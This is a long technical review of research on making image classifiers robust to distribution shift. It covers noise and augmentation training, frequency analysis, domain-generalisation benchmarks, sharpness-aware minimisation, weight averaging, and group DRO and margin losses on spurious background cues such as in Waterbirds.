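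Networks trained on a single distortion beat human observers on it by a large margin. On other distortions, they were sometimes slightly better than a network trained on normal photographs and sometimes worse. The most striking failure involved uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either was close to chance on the other.

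Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two noises. The networks handled all eight well, but their accuracy on the missing noise was only 11 to 14 per cent. A network trained on that noise reached more than 70 per cent. Adding distortions to the training set, at least up to eight, therefore did not produce a general tolerance of distortion.

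This is hard to reconcile with the results of Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, whose networks trained on Gaussian noise with a consistency penalty and reached 89.4 per cent on impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. They suggest that networks transfer badly when they memorise noise of one fixed strength, but Geirhos and colleagues also varied the strength. The consistency penalty cannot explain the difference either, because ordinary training on images with Gaussian noise reached 89.1 per cent. The penalty helped mainly on clean images, where it raised accuracy from 91.6 to 93.6 per cent. The results may differ because the images or the severity of the noise differed. Geirhos and colleagues also removed the colour and reduced the contrast to 30 per cent before adding uniform noise, so that test changed more than the type of noise.

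### Frequency and the harm to fog and contrast

Training a network with noise can make it worse on other corruptions. In earlier results, training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both improved accuracy on noise and many blurs but reduced it on fog and contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) set out to explain these results in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. On the most severe contrast corruption of CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66 to 55.29 per cent.

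Their explanation treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and form its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form the fine detail. Natural photographs are strongest at low frequencies, but Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures the fine detail first, and a network trained with it learns to depend on the broad patterns. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter those broad patterns.

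A small linear example shows how a penalty produces the same effect. Suppose that a broad pattern of strength 10 and a fine pattern of strength 1 predict the label equally well. A model can produce an output of 1 with a weight of 0.1 on the broad pattern or a weight of 1 on the fine one. The penalty on squared weights is 0.01 for the broad pattern and 1 for the fine one, so training pushes the model towards the broad pattern. A model that takes half its output from each pattern would use weights of 0.05 and 0.5. If noise moves both patterns by 2, the output changes by 0.2 in the broad-pattern model and by 1.1 in the mixed model. If fog moves the broad pattern by 8 and leaves the fine one alone, the changes are 0.8 and 0.4. By favouring the broad pattern, the penalty makes the model less sensitive to noise but twice as sensitive to fog. The Jacobian penalty should have a similar bias, since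 it also treats slopes in every direction alike, but Yin and colleagues did not test this.

Yin and colleagues tested the explanation on CIFAR-10 by adding a wave pattern of fixed size to the images, one frequency at a time. A normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial images made far fewer errors at high frequencies but more at the lowest. When random noise was confined to a narrow band of low frequencies, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the other two. As the explanation also predicted, filtering out fine detail before the images reached a network improved results on noise and blur but worsened them on fog and contrast.

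Frequency does not fully explain how training on noise affects robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption, which is mostly low-frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell from 96.1 to 90.9 per cent at the mildest severity and from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent at the worst. The fog corruption evidently has some structure that random noise lacks, even when the frequencies match. An engineer who expected fog and knew its frequencies could therefore still have chosen training noise that reduced accuracy on fog.

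Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, turned the frequency analysis into a family of penalties. They split the network's gradient with respect to the image into frequencies, then use the penalty to change how sensitive the network is to each frequency range. They report better accuracy on robustness evaluations. This gives the engineer more control than a uniform smoothness penalty does, but the engineer must also decide how sensitive the network should be to each range, which depends on which corruptions are likely.

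### Resemblance to the test corruptions

Varied augmentation did better than noise alone. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations chosen for accuracy on clean photographs, improved results on nearly all the CIFAR-10 corruptions. The later method AugMix combines random chains of operations, such as rotation and automatic contrast adjustment, with a consistency penalty. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis found that a ResNet-18 trained with AugMix reached 89.3 per cent accuracy over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, compared with 86.3 per cent for their own Gaussian-noise penalty and 90.7 per cent for the two together. On Tiny ImageNet, AugMix reached 36.0 per cent and the noise penalty 28.5 per cent.

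The broad robustness these methods seem to offer may come from augmentations that resemble the test corruptions. The benchmark's rule against training on those corruptions still allows augmentations that look very much like them. Mintun and colleagues (2021) examined this possibility in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They represented image transformations as points in a space where distance reflects how different their effects look, measured how close each augmentation was to each corruption, and found that closeness correlated strongly with performance.

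Mintun and colleagues then used this space to find new corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Recent augmentation methods were significantly less robust to these than to the original corruptions. They concluded that such methods may not generalise well beyond the existing benchmark. The result concerns augmentation rather than smoothness penalties, but it undermines the use of a high ImageNet-C score as evidence of robustness to unforeseen change. A researcher who compares several methods on ImageNet-C and keeps the best may be selecting the one whose training most resembles the test.

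### Models trained on images from the web

All of these experiments used networks trained on fairly small, curated collections. Many current vision models are trained on huge numbers of web images, which already include many blurred, foggy and heavily compressed photographs. *LAION-C* (2025) examines whether ImageNet-C is still out of distribution for such models, meaning unlike their training data, and introduces a benchmark designed for them. Its name refers to LAION, a public collection of web images.

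This complicates the idea of an unanticipated shift, because a model may have learned from thousands of foggy pictures even if its builders never thought about fog. If it then does well on the fog in ImageNet-C, the score cannot show whether regularisation helped or the training data already included enough fog.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that augmentation remains a dominant approach to corruption robustness, and describes training recipes that combine it with regularisation. The paper measures how many of a network's internal features stay reliable under Gaussian noise and fog, and finds fewer in the deeper layers. This result helps to locate the weakness inside a network, but it does not show how the network would handle a new corruption, because the corruptions tested have been familiar since 2019. To find out whether a smoothness penalty helps a web-trained model in unforeseen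 conditions, researchers would have to train the model on the same images with and without the penalty, then test both versions on corruptions absent from those images.

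## Image classifiers on newly collected scenes and unfamiliar styles

In use, image classifiers encounter photographs from other places, objects at odd angles, and drawings. Adding fog or noise to existing photographs with an algorithm doesn't produce these changes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether methods that help with computed changes also help with changes in scene and style. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. They call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness.

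Of the 204 models, 78 were standard, trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness. Another 86 used a method meant to increase robustness, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and datasets of video frames.

### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

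A method can raise accuracy on shifted images by making the model more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent under a shift, and another whose accuracy falls from 90 to 76. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

To separate the two effects, they plotted each standard model's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on ordinary ones and fitted a line. They then defined

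effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy the line predicts. The line is straight once each accuracy p is converted to log(p/(1 − p)).

For example, EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained partly on 300 million extra images from a Google collection, was 7.5 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. The line predicts a drop of 8.6 points for a standard model with the same accuracy on the original test set, so the network's effective robustness is 8.6 − 7.5 = 1.1 points.

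A model's effective robustness can also rise while its accuracy falls on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore report relative robustness as well, which is the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted test set when a method is applied to it. For example, on a test that scores a model by its worst answer among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without adversarial training.

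The line fitted the standard models very closely, with an r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Most of the robustness methods left models near it. The main exception was training on far more data, but this did not work reliably, since another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. If ordinary regularisation raises standard accuracy by reducing overfitting, it should usually raise accuracy on newly collected photographs too, but it does not close the gap between the two.

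Robustness to synthetic changes carried over poorly to newly collected images. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. A few corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on newly collected images better than the rest, but training on them did not produce substantial effective robustness on those images.

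The results were better for unfamiliar styles. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without adversarial training. One possible reason is that such networks rely on broad patterns, as Yin and colleagues found, and a painting may preserve those patterns even when its fine texture is unlike a photograph's.

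### Specialised penalties and plain training

In domain generalisation, a model trains on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and is tested on one left out of training, such as sketches. Researchers had proposed many penalties that use the differences between training domains, but had tested them under inconsistent conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets, leaving out each domain in a dataset in turn.

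The baseline was plain training, which minimises the average loss over all the training images. Several of the methods compared with it add a penalty to this loss. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's internal features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. Both assume that whatever the training domains have in common will also hold in the target domain.

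Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm the same networks, the same augmentation and 20 random choices of settings for each target domain. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks. When settings were chosen using images from the training domains, plain training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy. CORAL did best, with 67.2, and IRM reached 66.0.

Plain training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.5 for the previous best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They say the other methods might benefit from the same improvements, but in their comparison no algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average.

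### Choosing λ without the target domain

Domain generalisation allows no tuning on images from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing λ and the other settings. The simplest is to hold back some images from every training domain and pick the settings that give the best accuracy on them. Another is to leave out one whole training domain at a time, test on it, and average the results. The last is to use validation images from the target, which an engineer facing an unforeseen shift would not have. The table gives accuracy in per cent for plain training and IRM.

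| Settings chosen on | Colored MNIST: plain / IRM | Terra Incognita: plain / IRM | Average of seven datasets: plain / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training domains | 52.0 / 51.8 | 47.2 / 47.9 | 67.0 / 66.0 |
| Training domains left out in turn | 34.2 / 36.3 | 46.2 / 44.0 | 63.8 / 62.9 |
| Images from the target domain | 58.5 / 70.2 | 52.7 / 50.9 | 68.9 / 69.2 |

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour helps to predict the label, but the relation between colour and label varies across domains. The researchers who devised IRM also devised this dataset, and IRM's penalty is meant for this kind of spurious cue. IRM beat plain training by 11.7 points when settings were tuned on the target domain, but had no advantage when they were tuned on the training domains. Suitable settings therefore exist, but tuning on the training domains did not find them. Colour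 is as useful on images held back from those domains as it is in training, like the annotations on Freiesleben and Grote's X-rays.

The choice of rule can reverse the ranking. Averaged over all seven datasets, IRM is slightly ahead of plain training when tuned on the target and a point behind when tuned on the training domains. Its lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST; on the other six datasets, its average is about 1.8 points below that of plain training, even with target tuning. The rule also affects plain training. On Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs taken by cameras in different places, access to the target raised its accuracy by 5.5 points, more than any penalty gained there under the first rule.

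Leaving out whole domains gave lower average accuracy than holding back images from every domain, mostly because of Colored MNIST, even though it sounds like the better imitation of an unforeseen shift. Leaving out domains assumes that the target comes from the same pool of domains as the training data, and holding back images assumes that it resembles the training domains themselves, but neither assumption can be tested in advance.

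Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that its designers should supply that rule. They also asked researchers to disclose any tuning on the target data. Ashmore and colleagues' claim about regularisation needs the same addition, because finding a good λ may require knowledge of the shift even when the penalty itself does not.

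### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Some regularisers do not use domains. The most prominent family favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, over sharp minima, where the same changes raise it a lot. The intuition is that new data change the shape of the loss surface, and a model in the middle of a wide, low region will probably still have a low loss on those data.

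Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned this idea into a training method, usually known as SAM. It minimises

(maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)) + λ‖w‖²

where L is the training loss, w is the list of weights and ε is a change to them. The form resembles robust regression, except that the worst-case change applies to the weights instead of the data.

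Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0.05 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.08 and a curvature of 1. Moving a distance ρ away from a minimum raises the loss by about ½ × curvature × ρ². With ρ = 0.1, the increases are 0.5 and 0.005, so the worst-case losses are 0.55 and 0.085. The first minimum is therefore better under the ordinary training objective, and the second is better under SAM's.

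Finding the exact worst change at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it. The algorithm computes the gradient g of the loss on a batch of examples and moves the weights uphill from w to w + ρg/‖g‖. It computes a second gradient there, then returns to w and uses that gradient to take an ordinary training step.

The loss ½(w₁² + 4w₂²) has gradient (3, 4), with length 5, at the weights (3, 1). Moving a distance ρ = 0.5 uphill leads to (3.3, 1.4), where the gradient is (3.3, 5.6). Applying this second gradient to the original weights with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to (2.67, 0.44), whereas ordinary training would lead to (2.7, 0.6). Most of the extra movement is in w₂, the direction in which the loss curves more steeply.

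Each SAM step needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as usual. On CIFAR-10, SAM lowered one network's test error from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent, although the network already used strong augmentation. Foret and colleagues chose ρ on a tenth of the training set, and their theoretical bound assumes that training and test data share a distribution. Neither the bound nor the CIFAR-10 result concerns distribution shift.

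*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) reports tests of SAM under distribution shift on four small datasets. Average accuracy rose from 66.6 to 70.0 per cent with SAM. Most of the gain came from digits whose pixel values had all increased by the same amount, where accuracy rose from 85.0 to 93.9 per cent. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, accuracy was about 25 per cent without SAM and 26 per cent with it. Schapiro and Zhao used a learning rate ten times higher for SAM than for the baseline, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of flatness.

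### Averaging the weights

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) uses weight averaging to find flat minima. Cha, Chun and colleagues found that plain training tends to end at the edge of a flat region, while the average of several points along the training path lies nearer its centre. Their method trains the network as usual and monitors the loss on validation images from the training domains. When that loss first stops falling for a set number of iterations, the method starts recording the weights after every training step. It stops recording once the loss has stayed above 1.2 or 1.3 times its level when recording began for a second set period. The final model uses the average of all the recorded weights.

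On the five DomainBed datasets that contain real images, SWAD's average accuracy was 66.9 per cent, compared with 63.3 in the published results for plain training. Part of this difference came from the training conditions rather than weight averaging. Cha and colleagues trained three times as long on the largest dataset, and plain training reached 64.2 when they reran it under their own conditions. The fairer estimate of the gain is therefore 2.7 points, still larger than any gain in the original DomainBed comparison. SWAD did better than the rerun on every dataset.

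SAM averaged 64.5 per cent, only 0.3 points above the rerun of plain training. On Terra Incognita it reached 43.3 per cent, while plain training reached 46.1 in the published results and 47.8 in the rerun. A generic regulariser can therefore raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on photographs from a new location.

A separate experiment on PACS compared several regularisers on familiar and unfamiliar domains. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy on the familiar domains from 96.6 to 97.6 per cent but lowered it on the unfamiliar ones from 85.3 to 83.8. A consistency penalty called the Π-model also raised familiar-domain accuracy slightly and lowered unfamiliar-domain accuracy, to 83.5. SWAD improved both, raising accuracy on the unfamiliar domains to 87.1. The linear trend reported by Taori and colleagues, in which higher ordinary accuracy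 comes with higher accuracy under shift, therefore doesn't hold for every regulariser and every change of style.

Cha and colleagues chose SWAD's settings without using the target domains, but they compared versions of the algorithm by their accuracy on left-out domains of PACS and VLCS, so those results may have influenced its design. This concern applies less to the gains on the other datasets. SWAD also raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.7 to 38.8 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose by only half a point.

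Their theory gives weaker support. They prove that the error on the target is less than the sum of

- the worst training loss within a distance γ of the weights,
- half the average divergence between the target and the training domains, and
- a term for the limited number of training examples.

Flatness affects only the first term of the bound. The second depends on the divergence, which is twice the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any event. If a simple test could always tell sketches from photographs, that difference and the second term would both be 1. Since the loss in the theorem never exceeds 1, the bound would then guarantee nothing. The proof also assumes that the correct labels follow the same rule in every domain, so it excludes concept shift.

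### Whether flatness explains the gains

If flatness produces robustness, flatter models should generally do better under shift. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this on large collections of trained models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They used adaptive sharpness, in which each weight can change in proportion to its size. Ordinary sharpness is flawed because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten can change it without changing the network's answers.

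One study examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of images. All but one of the versions had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, with different settings. Versions in flatter minima consistently had higher error on ImageNet-R, on sketches and on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that an older network had misclassified. Higher learning rates probably explain much of this, because they went with flatter minima but also moved the model further from its pretrained features. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet from scratch, either sharpness had almost no relation to error or flatter minima again went with higher error, depending on how sharpness was computed.

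In those 56 models, weight decay, a classical regulariser that is in effect an ℓ2 penalty, was a better guide to error on unfamiliar images than flatness was. Among models that used the same kind of dropout, those with stronger weight decay fairly consistently had lower error on ImageNet-R, sketches and ImageNet-A. This is some of the more direct evidence that a simple norm penalty can help with unfamiliar styles, but it is only a correlation, and it may partly reflect better accuracy on ordinary images.

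Andriushchenko and colleagues used a small model to show why no single measure of sharpness could work everywhere. With one way of scaling the changes to the weights, average sharpness equals the sum of the model's absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. Both measures equal 2 for the coefficients (2, 0, 0). For (1, 1, 1), average sharpness is 3 and worst-case sharpness is 1, so this solution is sharper on average but flatter in the worst case. The average measure suits data in which few features matter, while the worst-case measure suits data in which many do. Choosing between them therefore requires an assumption about the data, much as choosing between the ridge and lasso penalties does.

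SWAD's gains stand despite this evidence, because a correlation across finished models cannot show what happens when an algorithm is designed to find flat solutions. But the evidence does cast doubt on flatness as the explanation, as does Cha and colleagues' own finding that SWAD combined with SAM averaged 65.5 per cent, less than SWAD alone. They suspect that SAM makes the recorded weights too similar for averaging to help much. If so, the benefit comes at least partly from combining varied models. An engineer could reasonably try weight averaging, but should not take a low sharpness value as evidence of robustness.

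### A penalty on attribution maps

A more recent penalty acts on the image regions that contribute most to a classifier's prediction, as marked by an attribution map. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, reasoned that when someone flips or rotates a photograph of a motorcycle, these regions should move with the motorcycle and not shift to the road.

Their algorithm divides the image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time, choosing those that best support the prediction, until the classifier recognises the object from the selected regions alone with a score of 0.7. It then transforms the image. The penalty is positive if, at any step, another region scores higher than the one matching the original choice, or nearly as high as it. Training applies the penalty only to images the model already classifies correctly and confidently.

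They fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet and tested it on five sets of unusual images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 35.4 | 29.3 | 36.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 |
| Stylised photographs | 28.5 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| Images from a diffusion model | 61.3 | 61.0 | 63.4 |

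The penalty was designed for flips and rotations, so its benefit on sketches and artworks is encouraging. Two earlier attribution penalties also improved on the original model on all five test sets. Four other penalties of the same general type each lowered accuracy on two to four of the sets. Those four also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, while the three successful penalties raised it, so an engineer with only ordinary validation data could have rejected the four. But that check is not sufficient, because plain fine-tuning also raised ordinary accuracy, from 81.4 to 82.2 per cent, and made the model worse on four of the five sets.

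This evidence is preliminary. The table has no error bars, and on sketches the new penalty beats the best earlier one by only 0.04 points. The preprint still contains drafting notes, and its text describes the two earlier penalties as inconsistent across the five sets, although both beat the original model on all of them.

### Whether these are the right tests

The people who built these benchmarks questioned them from the start. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked why anyone should expect a network trained only on realistic images to classify cartoons, when someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few. They suggested that medical images from different hospitals, or driving scenes from different cities, would make more realistic tests. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their seven natural shifts were a small sample that did not cover differences between demographic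 groups, and that other shifts would remain a concern even if a model solved all seven.

The benchmarks are useful for showing that a regulariser does not provide general robustness. Taori and colleagues point out that it may be hard to record data from a shift before deployment, in which case the advice to collect some examples is of no use. People manage without such examples and are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set. A classifier that loses accuracy there is therefore failing at a task that people can do, even if the particular images have little practical importance. The benchmarks are much less useful for showing that a regulariser will work in a particular hospital or city, because a gain on sketches may not carry over to a new scanner any better than gains on computed noise carried over to new photographs.

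## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds

A distribution shift can break the link between an object and its surroundings. A model that relies on that link will then fail even on clear, ordinary-looking pictures. To study this problem, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear over water and 95 per cent of the landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious cue. It is also a nuisance direction, because changing it never changes the correct answer.

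The training set has 4,795 images, and only 56 of them show waterbirds on land. The 95 per cent split implies about 180 landbirds over water, 1,060 waterbirds over water and 3,490 landbirds on land. A model that used only the background would classify about 4,550 training images correctly and get the other 240 wrong. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model classifies least accurately, would reveal this failure, but average accuracy would not, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set.

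### Training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Instead of the average loss over all images, group DRO minimises

the largest of the four groups' average losses

This is another form of training against an uncertainty set. The set contains every possible mixture of the four groups, so the 56 waterbirds on land can matter as much as the 3,490 landbirds on land.

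Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with each method, using either a standard weight penalty (λ = 0.0001), a much stronger one (λ = 1.0), or early stopping after one pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Regularisation | Average, test images: ordinary / group DRO | Worst group, training images: ordinary / group DRO | Worst group, test images: ordinary / group DRO |
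|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 97.3 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 / 96.6 | 35.7 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 74.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 |

With the weak penalty, both networks fitted every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. When every loss is close to zero, the average and the maximum are too, so it should matter little which of them training minimises. Group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds, but both methods scored 41.1 per cent on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which gender is a spurious cue for blond hair.

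The strong penalty stopped the networks from memorising everything, so they had to get some training images wrong. Ordinary training left the errors where they least affected the average. The networks classified only 35.7 per cent of the smallest group correctly, getting 36 of the 56 waterbirds on land wrong, but these errors lowered average training accuracy by only 0.75 points. The penalty on its own reduced worst-group accuracy on new images from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent, and early stopping reduced it even more.

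Group DRO uses the group labels to measure each group's loss separately. With 36 errors among 56 images, that group would have a very high loss, so training has to correct the errors. The penalty is then useful because it prevents the network from correcting them by memorising each image, which leaves features that mostly work on new images as well.

These labels record the background of every training image, so someone has to suspect that the background is misleading before training starts, which makes the shift an anticipated one. The labels do not have to be perfect, however. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 78.9 per cent, but ordinary training with the same strong penalty reached only 37.8 per cent.

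Choosing a better λ did not fix ordinary training either. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the penalty and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images, ordinary training reached 63.7 per cent on Waterbirds and group DRO reached 91.4. This version of group DRO could also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, because small groups are easier to overfit. With C = 2, this adds about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,490 landbirds on land. The validation images also helped with tuning, because half of each kind of bird appeared over each background. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, which is what an engineer would normally have.

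A strong weight penalty does not suit every network. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, stronger penalties did not help the language model BERT, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 77.7 per cent.

### Why a generic penalty can favour the background

A weight penalty favours strongly expressed features, as in the earlier example of broad and fine patterns. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analysed this preference in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using a model in which the spurious feature has a larger scale than the real one.

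Suppose that the background has strength 10 and the bird has strength 1. Both are positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds in every training image. A linear model with weight b on the background and weight s on the bird classifies a waterbird with an output of at least 1 if

10b + s ≥ 1

The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is b = 10/101 and s = 1/101, or about 0.099 and 0.0099. The background contributes 0.99 of the output and the bird 0.01. The squared weights sum to about 0.01, compared with 1 for a model that uses only the bird. For a waterbird on land, the background's contribution changes sign, so the output is −0.98 and the model classifies the bird as a landbird.

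The model can memorise a few exceptions in the training set instead of using the bird to classify them. Suppose there are ten exceptions, each with a unique pattern of leaves or ripples of strength 20. A model that uses only the background needs a weight of 0.1 on it, which gives these images an output of 1 in the wrong direction. A weight of 0.1 on each unique pattern adds 2 in the right direction and corrects the error. The squared weights then sum to 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11, still much less than 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights uses the bird a little, but about 90 per cent of its output on a typical image comes from the background. It classifies every training image correctly but fails on new exceptions, because it has not memorised their patterns.

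Puli and colleagues proved a general version of this for data with many noisy features. In their experiment, a linear model with 300 features was trained on 1,000 examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time. It classified all the training examples correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40 per cent, worse than guessing, on test data where the agreement was 10 per cent. The model had no explicit penalty, but when a model can classify every training example correctly, long training with the usual classification loss favours small weights, as a penalty would. Adding an ℓ2 penalty did not remove the problem.

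Memorisation also helps explain why larger networks can do worse on small groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, attribute this to a bias towards memorising fewer examples. On Waterbirds, a network that uses the background has only about 240 exceptions to memorise. Discarding part of the majority groups reduced the error on minority groups, but a developer needs group labels to know which images to discard.

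An older explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first. According to Puli and colleagues, earlier studies found that networks learn a linear rule before a non-linear one, and can prefer an easily extracted feature to a more predictive one. The background may be the simpler feature, since water is probably easier to recognise than a gull. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the start of training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. It also cannot explain a preference between two features that are both linear, as in the example above.

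A penalty can make a model rely on a spurious feature even if that feature has the same scale as the core feature, which determines the answer apart from noise. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied ridge regression on a core feature and a spurious feature correlated with it. The expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero with no penalty and enough data, but it is generally nonzero with a penalty.

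For example, suppose that both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9 and the answer equals the core feature. With unlimited data and λ = 0, ridge regression gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.725 and 0.225. Sharing the weight reduces the sum of the squared weights from 1 to 0.58 and causes a mean squared error of only 0.015, because the two features usually agree. If the features are uncorrelated when the model is used, the error rises to 0.126.

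Bombari and Mondelli also proved that the λ with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with λ. This applies to Ashmore and colleagues' claim because, in this model, tuning λ on ordinary validation data makes the regression depend partly on the spurious feature. The proof covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, but experiments with coloured digits and small photographs supported the result.

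### Equal margins without group labels

Puli and colleagues changed the preference itself. A classifier's margin on an image is its output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so the margin is positive when the answer is right. During training, a model that uses the background tends to have larger margins on images with the usual background than on exceptions. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that encourage the same margin on every image. One of them is

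log(1 + e^−m) + λm²

where m is the margin. The first part is the usual loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows. The second makes very large margins expensive. With λ = 0.1, the total is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 for every image, whatever its background. They proved that if a linear model has fewer features than training examples, and every example contains random noise, only the feature that determines the label can produce equal margins.

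They tested four such losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups are a spurious cue for toxicity. None of the losses used group labels in training. For comparison, they included Just Train Twice, which trains one model and then trains a second that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first with settings chosen using group labels on the validation data and then with settings chosen without them.

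| Method | Waterbirds: with / without | CelebA: with / without | CivilComments: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Range of the four margin losses | 75.9–80.5 / 74.5–78.7 | 79.4–82.8 / 70.3–76.7 | 67.8–69.9 / 65.6–67.8 |

Every margin loss beat ordinary training on every dataset, even without group labels. This is some of the best evidence that a regulariser can reduce reliance on a cue nobody has labelled. The Waterbirds result is weaker than it looks because the standard validation set is balanced across backgrounds, so choosing settings by validation accuracy favours models that ignore the background, even without group labels. The gains of 13 to 19 points on CelebA are more convincing because its validation images were not rebalanced.

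Each figure is an average over only two training runs. The theory assumes that some feature determines the label perfectly, which is reasonable for a bird's body but less reasonable for the toxicity of a comment. If the cue is as reliable as the real feature throughout the training data, a model can give every image the same margin by using either one, so the new losses would not necessarily favour the real feature.

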